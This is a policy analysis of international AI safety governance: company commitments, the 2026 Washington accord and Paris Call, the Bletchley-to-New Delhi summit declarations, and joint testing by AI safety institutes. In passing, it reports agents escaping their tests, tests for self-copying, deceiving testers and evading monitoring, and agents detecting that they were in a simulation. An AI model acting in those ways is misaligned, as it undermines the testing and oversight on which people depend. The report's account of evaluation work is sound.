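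These laws give UN diplomats evidence that company commitments can be turned into law. They also weaken the American objection about cost. The largest American developers already have to publish frameworks in California and must satisfy the EU if they want to sell there, so a UN recommendation to the same effect would add little to their costs. But the federal government has not adopted any such law, and Congress has tried to override state rules on AI. An American delegate could therefore accurately say that the federal government does not regard California's law as national policy.

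### The Chinese commitments

In December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments drafted by China's AI Industry Alliance, a body close to the government. The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu. They agreed to set up safety teams, test their models before release, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their safety practices, and support research on the risks of advanced systems.

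Much of this matches the Western promises, especially on testing and security. But the Chinese companies did not promise to name a level of risk at which they would refuse to build or release a model. Zhipu, which signed both texts, has made that promise abroad, but most of its domestic competitors have not made it at all.

A sponsor at the UN could base a text on the commitments that the two sets share, and could accurately say that leading companies in both countries had already agreed to them. The text would cover testing, security and disclosure but omit the threshold. A duty to legislate would be less new to China than to the United States, because China already requires companies to pass a security assessment and register before they offer many generative AI services to the public. But those rules mainly concern content and social stability, so China would also need new provisions for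 catastrophic risk.

### Two agreements in the autumn of 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face led to two new sets of promises within six weeks of each other. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to put in place "robust internal controls", have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and form a board committee to review the results. The controls are supposed to monitor each model's capabilities and alignment and stop it hacking into other systems.

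Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it had no enforcement mechanism and at first no deadlines. The White House published some in early December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to set up an internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and should "aim" to hold the first meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

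The accord is more specific than the Seoul commitments about who checks the company, but it includes no threshold and no promise to stop if the check goes badly. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US telecommunications regulator now at the Brookings Institution, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) that companies remain free to define the scope of their own oversight. Avani Desai makes a related complaint about the independence of the auditors in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026). Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules on who may do them. The concern is still fair, because a company that chooses and pays its auditor, and decides what the auditor examines, can usually find one that is easy to satisfy.

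France organised the second agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, signed it on 9 November at a meeting hosted by President Macron. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies that signed both the Washington accord and the Paris Call.

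The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the six original signatory countries and says that the text is open to new endorsements. A day later, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, not including Japan's Sakana AI. The wording also differs slightly, with "verification" among the urgent priorities in the Dutch and French versions but not in the Canadian one. Anyone who wanted to annex the Paris Call to a UN resolution would first have to find out which version the signatories had agreed to.

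Developers that signed the declaration promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised to have a way of shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. This goes further than most earlier texts and is relevant to agents that escape from a test. Their promise on outside testing is much weaker, because they will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices". The French safety group CeSIA said that the declaration lacked teeth.

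Unlike the Seoul commitments, the Paris Call includes promises by governments. They recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders, and promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories also committed to strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". This commitment reinforces the law in countries that have such standards, but companies have nothing to comply with in countries that have none.

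The Paris Call would be a natural starting point for a French or British initiative at the United Nations. It refers to the Security Council's meeting of 23 September and to the Seoul commitments. But only nine states have signed it, which is a very small base of support. Russia would object that companies helped write it, and the United States did not sign when it had the chance.

### Whether to enforce what companies offer

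Wheeler argued in July 2026 that governments must make the standards companies offer enforceable, and returned to the subject that September in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (Wheeler). The companies have partly accepted this. They intended their commitments to the Biden White House to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The accord with Trump includes a similar statement that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

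There is a serious case for waiting to make company commitments binding. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, companies can try out different methods under a voluntary promise, revise them quickly and use the same ones in every country. A lawyer who expects a penalty will remove anything ambitious from a safety framework before it is published. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the September accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though with open questions. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator under the White House's control. That argument is more about who should do the checking than against checks.

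Another reason Trump gave was that models are so complex that it is very hard for an outsider to "get into" them. But the accord he signed depends on outside auditors doing so, and auditors who can do this for a company can also do it for a government.

The record supports Wheeler on disclosure and on keeping to a published framework. Companies provided no public evidence for about half of their White House promises, and two leading developers loosened their safety policies with their rivals in mind. Both problems are likely to persist without a rule that applies to everyone. The case for writing exact thresholds into law is much weaker, because nobody has shown that governments can yet set them well, and a wrong number might be hard to change, especially in a UN text.

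That suggests a fairly modest General Assembly resolution recommending that states require frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and explain any changes. This would fit what Russia and China told the Security Council in September. The United States would probably vote against it, and it would not reach 11 of the 20 Seoul signatories unless the US federal government or California acted. The promise to stop would remain only in the frameworks of companies that chose to keep it.

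## The Bletchley Declaration and the summit declarations that followed

Governments also issued declarations at the summits where companies made their promises. The strongest candidate to take to the United Nations is the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, because China and the United States both signed it, acknowledging that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm. The only main summit declaration both have signed since then is the one from New Delhi in February 2026, which does not contain the word "risk".

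### What the signatories agreed at Bletchley

Much of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) is about AI in general. The passage on frontier AI covers highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed "today's most advanced models", along with some narrower systems that could cause harm. The signatories named two sources of danger, deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which means that a system does something its makers did not want and cannot easily prevent. They were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. In the declaration's best-known sentence, they wrote that there is "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

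The governments set themselves two main tasks. The first was to identify the risks they shared and build a common scientific understanding of them. The second was for each to develop its own policies according to the level of risk, including ways to measure and test models and enough public-sector expertise to use them. They accepted that these policies might differ "based on national circumstances". They also resolved to support a network of research on frontier safety and to continue a global dialogue. They planned to meet again in 2024 but set no dates for the other commitments.

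The signatories asked even less of companies. They affirmed that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, to be met through testing and other appropriate measures. They also encouraged everyone concerned to be open about plans to measure and reduce harmful capabilities, but only to a "context-appropriate" degree. A developer could comply without publishing any test results, and the text would not require it to hold back a dangerous model.

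Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration at the summit, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. The 29 countries include every permanent member of the Security Council except Russia. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda are the only African signatories, and Brazil and Chile are the only ones from Latin America.

### How China came to sign

Britain invited China despite objections at home. According to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), Liz Truss, a former prime minister from the governing party, urged Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in a letter to reconsider the invitation and stressed the need to work with allies. The British government recognised that some of China's interests differed greatly from those of democracies, but thought potential catastrophic harms made China's presence necessary. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) called the decision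 politically difficult but correct, and its results "powerful".

China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice minister of science and technology. According to Reuters, Wu told the summit that all countries, whatever their size, have equal rights to develop and use AI, and that China was willing to talk to all sides about safety and contribute to an international mechanism with global participation. Wu also called for a testing and assessment system (RTHK, *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit*, 2023). The delegation urged more representation for developing countries in AI governance (Xinhua, *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, 2023).

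Much of this restated the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi Jinping had announced two weeks earlier, and the declaration contained enough of the same material to make it easy for China to sign. The signatories welcomed policies to help developing countries build up their AI capacity, and promised to extend their cooperation to more countries. China gave up nothing by agreeing to this, and it gained a part in writing a text on frontier AI. The G7 had not offered China such a part in the Hiroshima Code, which it published a few days earlier.

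Signing the Bletchley Declaration committed China to very little. The declaration did not require China to test its developers' models, show anyone the results or adopt any particular law. On the second day of the summit, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading developers on government testing of new models. China's signature also did not commit it to anything later summits produced. MLex (2024) reported that China attended the ministers' meetings in Seoul six months later but was not part of the agreements.

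### The four declarations side by side

At the Seoul summit, the leaders of ten countries and the EU issued a declaration and annexed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024), which led to the International Network of testing bodies. The next day, a larger group issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (copy from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2024). The table uses the ministers' text because it has more signatories and contains more about severe risks.

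| Declaration | Countries, not counting the EU | United States | China | Severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28, now 29 | Signed | Signed | Potential for catastrophic harm, through misuse or problems of control |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 | Signed | Attended but did not sign | Help with chemical or biological weapons, models that evade human oversight, and a plan for shared thresholds |
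| Paris, February 2025 | 58 | Did not sign | Signed | None named, but praise for the earlier summits' work on safety |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 89 | Signed | Signed | None named, only "potential security aspects" |

The count for Paris comes from the list that the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published, which includes the Vatican, a state that is not a UN member. The Wire reported a higher count of 61 countries, and the list in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) also includes UNESCO, the UN itself and private bodies such as the AI company Hugging Face. The Assembly never voted on the statement, so the UN's name on that list does not show that its members approved it.

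The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as signatories. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that Costa Rica and Guatemala, which are not on that list, joined within days of the summit. Of the four summit declarations, only New Delhi's was signed by all five permanent members of the Security Council.

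### Whether more signatures meant weaker content

The wording became weaker as the list of signatories grew. At Bletchley, governments affirmed that deepening their understanding of the risks, and of actions to address them, was "especially urgent". In New Delhi, they noted that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important". The later sentence appears to be based on the earlier one, but it refers to "aspects" instead of risks and omits both the urgency and the mention of actions.

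The New Delhi declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safe" or "safety". The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement* (2026) misquotes the declaration, where the phrase is "secure, trustworthy and robust". The signatories mostly only "take note of" the summit's own products, such as a charter on wider access to AI. Negotiators had also renamed a planned collection of testing tools and benchmarks from "AI Safety Commons" to "Trusted AI Commons", according to DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026).

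Four texts are a very small sample, and the Seoul and Paris summits do not fit a simple pattern in which declarations gain signatures by giving up content. The Seoul ministers' statement had almost as many signatories as the Bletchley Declaration, yet it was more specific about severe risks. Dawn's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at summit* reports that the ministers described AI that could help non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons. They also planned to work out thresholds for such risks. China signed at Bletchley but not at Seoul. The thresholds may not be the reason, because China had called for testing and assessment at Bletchley. It may equally have objected to joining a process whose leaders' text came from the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore and South Korea.

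In Paris, governments said almost nothing about severe risks, and the United States and Britain still refused to sign. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that the United States gave no immediate reason. The new Trump administration had a good deal to dislike in the statement, including passages on gender equality and market concentration and a commitment to start the UN's Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel. None of these appears in the New Delhi declaration, which does not mention the UN. Britain said that it could not agree to every part of the Paris text and that it signed only what was in its national interest. A British spokesperson complained that the statement did not deal sufficiently with national security, so weak content may have been a reason for Britain not to sign.

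The hosts' priorities explain much of the change. Britain called its meeting the AI Safety Summit and built it around the most extreme risks, and South Korea kept a similar focus, as DW recounts. France wanted "action" and backed a public-interest AI platform. India wanted "impact", especially wider use of AI in poorer countries, and organised its declaration around seven "chakras", or pillars, such as science, skills and access to computing. If a host cares mostly about adoption, the declaration will probably focus on it too, however many governments sign.

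The change of government in Washington came between Seoul and Paris, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the hosts' choices. DGA Group believes that negotiators softened parts of the New Delhi text under external pressure, but does not identify who applied it. The American delegation is an obvious candidate, given its opposition to regulation. The omission of "inclusivity", a favourite theme of India's own prime minister, is stronger evidence of American pressure than the new name for the testing tools.

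The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a draft dated 10 February, nine days before the declaration. It is almost identical to the final version but leaves the number of countries blank, which suggests that most governments signed a text that was already settled and did not water it down at the summit. India may still have kept the text mild in the hope that many countries would sign. If so, the content was weak because India expected other countries to reject stronger wording, not because any of the 89 countries objected.

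Of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley, 26 also signed in New Delhi, so the absence of original signatories cannot explain the weaker text either. All 26 had already accepted the Bletchley sentence on catastrophic harm. New Zealand is the only country known to have joined the Bletchley Declaration later, and it accepted the text unchanged. Nobody appears to have made a serious effort to get the other 164 UN members to accept the sentence.

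### What an Assembly resolution could reuse

A sponsor could copy the Bletchley Declaration's passages on frontier AI into a UN General Assembly resolution. The 28 countries that signed the declaration would then vote on text they had already agreed to, and any that objected would have to explain what had changed.

The United States can easily answer that the Biden administration negotiated the declaration and the present government did not. But it was still on the British list of signatories when Britain updated the page in February 2025, two days after the Paris summit. The present government also signed the New Delhi declaration. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that this signature may show some openness to voluntary, non-binding cooperation, even though the United States rejects global rules and institutions. An Assembly resolution would also be non-binding,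 but it would differ from the New Delhi declaration in its subject and in being a UN document. The American record suggests that its being a UN document would cause more trouble than its subject.

The Bletchley Declaration's sentence on catastrophic harm is the best one to take to the United Nations. It requires nothing of anyone, and Resolution 78/265 has nothing comparable. Russia has not signed the declaration, but it told the Security Council that human control of AI comes first, so it would have difficulty opposing a warning about loss of control. Americans and Chinese can also discuss that danger with each other. *Ahead of Beijing*, an Institute for Security and Technology paper by three American researchers who visited Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026, concludes that there is a basis for structured talks on it. The White House has dismissed some AI risks as speculative, but loss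 of control has been harder to dismiss that way since OpenAI's agents broke out of their tests in July.

Drafters of later resolutions could quote the sentence as agreed language, as Russia did with the human rights wording from 78/265, so a delegation that wanted a clause on testing for biological or cyber risks would no longer have to persuade the Assembly that such risks exist. The sentence would also remove one defence under a due diligence duty, because a government that had voted for it could hardly claim later that nobody had foreseen serious harm from a developer on its territory.

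The sentence on developers' "particularly strong responsibility" could probably pass as well. China told the Security Council that technology companies should accept public oversight, and President Trump's accord with six companies has "Frontier Responsibilities" in its title. Members without a frontier developer lose nothing by saying that those who build the models bear the main burden. A legislator could cite the sentence to support a domestic law, though a company could reply that it already meets its responsibility in its own way.

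The passage on national policies is the closest the Bletchley Declaration comes to a request for government action. The Assembly could encourage each member to develop policies suited to the level of risk, supported by testing tools and public-sector expertise. The passage allows approaches to differ with national circumstances, which would meet Russia's demand that states decide on controls for themselves. That flexibility would also let a government count almost any AI policy as compliance, so the passage would be much more useful if the Assembly also requested regular reports.

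Other parts are better left out. The reference to disinformation would give the United States reason to object to the content as well as the forum. The promises of a research network and a global dialogue would reopen arguments about the UN bodies that have since taken up similar work, and the United States voted against the appointment of one of them. But a sponsor that drops sentences can no longer claim to be only repeating what others have signed. Developing countries would then want to add their own, most likely on funding and technology, which the Bletchley Declaration welcomes only in general terms.

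Some of the Bletchley Declaration's wording would need updating even if a UN resolution otherwise copied it exactly. "Today's most advanced models" meant those of November 2023, and many ordinary models have since overtaken them. A resolution would have to define frontier AI relative to the most advanced models at the date of its adoption or, better, to the most capable models at any given time. The statement that problems of control "may arise" is also out of date.

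The Bletchley text has no exact thresholds or deadlines that negotiators could weaken, so a sponsor risks less with it than with a company code. The sponsor could still end up worse off by insisting on consensus. A single delegation could then demand the removal of "catastrophic" in return for its support, and opponents could later point out that the Assembly had considered the word and left it out. A sponsor would do better to keep the word and accept a vote, since the First Committee's votes on military AI suggest that a majority would not readily delete a sentence that imposes no burden on it.

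A resolution based on the New Delhi declaration would be much easier to pass, perhaps without a vote, since every permanent member has signed that text. But it would add almost nothing on frontier AI, because the Assembly had already gone further in resolution 78/265, which at least encouraged testing before deployment.

### The summit in Geneva

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible for communications, announced the dates in July 2026 at the UN's Global Dialogue, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028, according to SWI swissinfo.ch. The Geneva summit is separate from AI for Good, an event in the same city that Switzerland co-hosts and the International Telecommunication Union organises with some 40 UN agencies.

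The Swiss government wants the summit to work alongside the UN but has not announced any plan to take the summit's results to the General Assembly. Thomas Schneider, a Swiss ambassador, promised to build on both the earlier summits and the UN's forums without duplicating them. His *From New Delhi to Geneva* (Schneider, 2026) compares AI with engines, which are governed by thousands of separate technical, legal and social norms, and argues that no single institution or instrument can govern AI alone. That argument counts against a world AI authority but is compatible with a short Assembly resolution on severe risks. Rösti has since said that Switzerland wants to link norm-making more closely with science, technology and practical use.

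A sponsor could bring a text from Geneva to the Assembly's committees within five months, since they usually consider drafts in October and November. The Netherlands and South Korea used this route for military AI in 2024. Switzerland would first need a summit text that addresses frontier risk. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI" as one of two priorities. This restores the word "safe", which was missing in New Delhi, but a priority about how people use AI does not necessarily cover what developers build.

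## Testing practices of AI safety institutes

A promise to withhold dangerous models does little unless someone can find out which models are dangerous. Several governments have set up safety institutes to do this, where engineers and scientists test advanced models, sometimes before release. Most of these institutes can only advise, the main exception being the EU's AI Office, which also enforces the AI Act.

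### How an institute tests a model

In late 2024 the American and British institutes tested two models before their release, first an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. According to NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute, staff from both countries had access to o1 for a limited period. They ran separate but complementary tests and gave OpenAI their findings before the release.

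Institutes look mainly for three kinds of danger. In cyber tests, they ask a model to break into practice systems. In biological and chemical tests, they assess whether it would give someone without specialist training real help in making a weapon. In tests for loss of control, they check whether it can, for example, copy itself, deceive its testers or evade monitoring. Institutes also test software skills, partly because a model that is good at AI research could help build its successors with little human supervision.

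A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Testers try to get a model to do its best by, for example, rewording instructions, providing tools and allowing more attempts. This work, called "elicitation", takes a lot of skilled labour.

AI safety institutes keep some of their testing secret. The American and British institutes both tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet but published only the American results on biology, as MLex reported in *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024). Canada's institute has since argued for as much openness as possible about a test's purpose and methods, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It would still withhold weapons-related and cyber test data, and details of how testers bypassed a model's safeguards. Attackers could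 use these details, and published questions could end up in the training data of a developer's next model, which would make its score meaningless.

### Access before release

The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, depends on agreements with developers. Tanner and colleagues report that it reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

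A month later, President Trump's executive order created a second channel, with up to 30 days of access to models before release, but the order does not directly mention testing. Officials decide which models it covers through a classified process led by the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency. NIST has only a consultative role, and it is unclear whether the new channel will contribute to the institute's tests or run separately. If the security agencies do most of the testing, other governments will probably see fewer of the results.

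Both channels are voluntary, so a developer can delay or refuse access, as three of the four companies that promised it at Bletchley apparently did for months. Several companies have recently said they want outside evaluators to work inside their organisations. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, welcomed the idea but set conditions. The developer should not own the evaluator, do other significant business with it or make its payment depend on its findings. Evaluators should also disclose what access they had. A government could copy these conditions into its own rules even if it had no access to unreleased models.

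### The International Network

Ten institutes and government offices launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. They came from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its mission statement (2024), the network described its members as technical organisations that help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest ways to reduce them.

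After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the renaming to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name also suits an American administration that dislikes talk of safety, and may have helped keep the United States in the group.

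The Network met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first best-practice guidance at about the same time. The guidance is for outside evaluators and covers how to choose a test, keep results comparable, elicit a model's abilities and record what happened. It builds on a NIST publication, so much of its content may already be acceptable to the US government. The members plan to work on AI agents next.

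Joint testing has slowed, however. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found three published exercises by the whole Network. The United States did not take part in the last one, in July 2025. Smaller groups of members have continued to test together. Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) tested whether agents expose sensitive data during ordinary use, without an attack.

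### What the joint tests found

| Exercise | Led by | Models | Subjects | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, general knowledge | 14, in the general knowledge test |
| February 2025 | Singapore | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Requests for help with crime, privacy breaches and piracy, and attempts to get round safeguards | 10 |
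| July 2025 | Singapore, United Kingdom | Not named | Agents' handling of fraud, sensitive data and hacking tasks | 9, in the fraud and data tests |

The first exercise covered harmless subjects because the institutes mainly wanted to see whether they could test the same model and get the same results. At first their results differed. On a set of school mathematics problems, Llama scored 89.9% in Singapore, 94.8% in Britain and 96.4% in the United States, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The teams compared their code and found that they had extracted the model's answers differently and set different limits on the length of its output. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

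The reading scores differed even more. Out of 100, Llama scored 73.3 in Britain, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the United States. The gap came from how the teams ran the test rather than from a bug they could fix. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time improving the instructions it gave the model.

In the second exercise, the difficulty was scoring the answers. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and had both people and another AI model judge the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that people found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English, and weakest against attempts to get round them. But the AI judge disagreed with the human judges on 18.9%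 of the Japanese answers and 15% of those in Telugu, an Indian language. Most often, this was because a model had given a warning followed by the harmful information, and the AI judge had accepted the answer because of the warning.

Local law also affected what counted as a harmful answer. Canada's team pointed out that the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* expired there in 2016, so a prompt about copying the poem no longer tested whether a model would help with piracy.

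The third exercise was the largest. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that agents handled only about 46% of the fraud and data tasks safely with one model and 23% with the other. The two AI judges disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. A few agents also detected that they were in a simulation, which makes a test a less reliable guide to how they behave in real use.

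In Farsi, some agents looked safer than they were because they often started a harmful task but could not use the tools needed to finish it. Canada's team therefore expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. A regulator who saw only the score could easily mistake the agents' incompetence for a safeguard.

In the hacking part of the exercise, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two models on two sets of practice tasks. Most changes to the setup made little difference. New instructions had no significant effect, and raising the amount of text a model could process from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text) brought almost no extra successes. The choice of tasks mattered far more. One model solved about 68% of the tasks in the easier set and 11% in the harder one, and the other about 57% and 8%. Mistakes in the tests also lowered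 some scores. One task's instructions misnamed a file, which caused four of one agent's ten attempts to fail.

### Why the setup matters for a shared standard

Suppose a UN text required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80 on a particular test. Based on the 2024 reading scores, the same model would have needed those safeguards under the American team's result but not under the British or Singaporean team's. All three teams were competent and used the same public questions.

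Poor elicitation is a more serious error when the test is for a dangerous ability, because it makes the model look safer than it is. This would benefit a developer in a hurry to release a model or a government that wanted to attract developers. A shared standard therefore has to cover how hard testers try to elicit the ability, as well as which questions they ask.

The hacking results are more encouraging, since the three teams started from a common setup and found that most variations had little effect. But the teams tested only two models, and Seah and colleagues warn that a low limit on text might hide what more capable models can do. It would be safer for a standard to require testers to report their settings and show that more effort would not have raised the score than to fix the settings in a UN document that might stay in force for years.

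### A biological-misuse test as an example

Every state could share some parts of a test of whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, but almost no state could share certain other parts.

| Part of the test | Could all states share it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary, such as "uplift" for the help a model gives beyond what a person could find without it | Yes | It reveals nothing dangerous |
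| Format of the report, including the model version, the length of access, the number of attempts and whether safeguards were on | Yes | Readers need it to compare results |
| Outline of the protocol, such as comparing people who use the model with people who do not | Yes | The method is useful without the questions |
| Acceptance of another institute's result | Only between some institutes | It depends on trust in work that outsiders cannot fully check |
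| The questions and the experts' answers | No | They could help an attacker, or end up in a model's training data |
| The unreleased model | No | The developer controls access and fears leaks |

The first three parts are close to what Costa Rica suggested at the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), the aim would be "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, with shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documents and methods for testing in many languages. A General Assembly resolution could recommend all of this without asking any developer to hand over a model.

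Accepting another institute's result is harder. A government might accept only that the institute ran the test properly, which is a technical judgment, or it might also accept that the remaining risk is tolerable, which depends on how much risk a society is willing to take. A UN text should cover only the technical judgment, because otherwise small states could be bound by a larger state's tolerance for risk.

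Ordinary laboratories have a system for accepting each other's work. Accreditation bodies check them against an international standard, ISO/IEC 17025, and laboratories demonstrate competence by testing identical samples and comparing the results. The Network's first exercise was in effect such a comparison, and it exposed a mistake that Singapore could then correct. Institutes could compare results on harmless questions and use them as evidence that they are competent to run the secret tests. This would not prove that the secret questions were good, so a few experts from other countries would probably still have to inspect them in confidence.

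### China's separate system

China is not a member of the Network. Its counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which brings together existing Chinese institutions and debuted around the Paris summit in February 2025. One member is the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which calls itself Beijing-AISI in English. Zeng Yi of that institute co-led the World Internet Conference's report on AI safety, which mentions the Network and its joint tests, without criticism, as an example of what the United States had done for AI governance.

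In July 2026, the same month the Network met in Seoul, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology launched its own evaluation initiative at the AI for Good summit of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) in Geneva. The academy, a research body under China's industry ministry, called on organisations around the world to pool their testing capacity and benchmarks, according to Tanner and colleagues.

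The initiative could rival the Network, and it has the advantage of inviting everyone, while the Network has only ten members. A developing country with no institute might well prefer it. But so far the initiative is a call for cooperation, with no published joint tests comparable to the Network's three. Its prospects depend largely on whether Chinese testers publish their methods and let outsiders repeat their work.

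Companies in many countries use both American and Chinese models, so if the two systems developed separately, those countries' governments would have to compare reports that used different terms and scales. Separate development could do little harm for some years if each country tested only its own models. The Network and the academy could start with a joint exercise on an open-weight model, which anyone can download. They would learn whether they could reproduce each other's scores, and neither would have to share secret questions or an unreleased model.

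### The UN, the ITU or the standards bodies

The General Assembly could recommend common terms and report formats, but it is a poor place to write them because its delegates are diplomats. Russia would probably accept a text that left testing to national authorities, and China would have little reason to object to the content if the text did not make the Network the authority on testing. The United States would probably object again to using the General Assembly, even if most of the text came from NIST.

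The ITU has more technical expertise. One of its study groups already works on AI benchmarks, and China's academy has chosen to work there. But American officials may be suspicious of the ITU simply because it is a UN agency. They could also reasonably worry that China would have a head start in the negotiations because it launched its initiative at an ITU event.

ISO and the IEC, the two main international standards bodies, are probably the better choice. They are outside the UN, and both American and Chinese experts take part in their work on AI. A government or company can use their standards without a treaty. Their main weakness is that they are slow. Europe's standards bodies had a law to support and deadlines to meet. Even so, the approval of a first AI standard came two years after the AI Act came into force, and participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise counted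 it as one of the successes of summer 2026. The Network could publish working guidance in the meantime and submit the more stable parts for standardisation.

The Assembly could then limit itself to encouraging members to use the resulting standards and asking richer states to help others apply them, much as it already takes note of work by UN agencies. This would also partly answer the American objection, because no UN body would write the tests or see the models.

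### The New York University proposal

Camelli and de Mooij (2026), of New York University's Center on International Cooperation, would give the UN a larger role. Their *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* proposes a single "roadmap" with six annexes, the first of which is a Global Frontier AI Evaluation Framework. National regulators and the UN's Scientific Panel would develop this framework together. It would contain a common approach to testing, shared risk categories, disclosure thresholds and minimum transparency requirements.

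Another annex would provide templates for governments that wanted to recognise each other's arrangements, and would leave technical standards to the ITU, ISO and IEC. The work would take 24 months, with six to agree on priorities, twelve to draft and six to negotiate a text for the General Assembly. Camelli and de Mooij want developers involved from the beginning, since they hold most of the information about their models.

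Much of the proposal matches what states could realistically share, and it sensibly avoids creating a new standards body. The role it gives the Scientific Panel is more doubtful. Camelli and de Mooij expect the panel to define test protocols and recommend benchmarks, but the panel's co-chairs declined to make policy recommendations in their first report because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The panel could still review which tests are reliable, but its 40 members cannot replace institutes that run tests every week. The Global Dialogue, where the roadmap would take shape, is also not a negotiating body.

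A more basic objection is that most states could not use the framework. Camelli and de Mooij acknowledge that many have no safety-testing infrastructure, and cite an ITU report that more than 150 countries have none of the data centres used for AI work. Expertise and institutional support can also be lacking. Adan and colleagues describe a study of fetal ultrasound scans from five African countries that ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card. African hospitals supplied the scans, but researchers elsewhere designed the study and analysed the data because the African sites lacked the expertise and institutional support.

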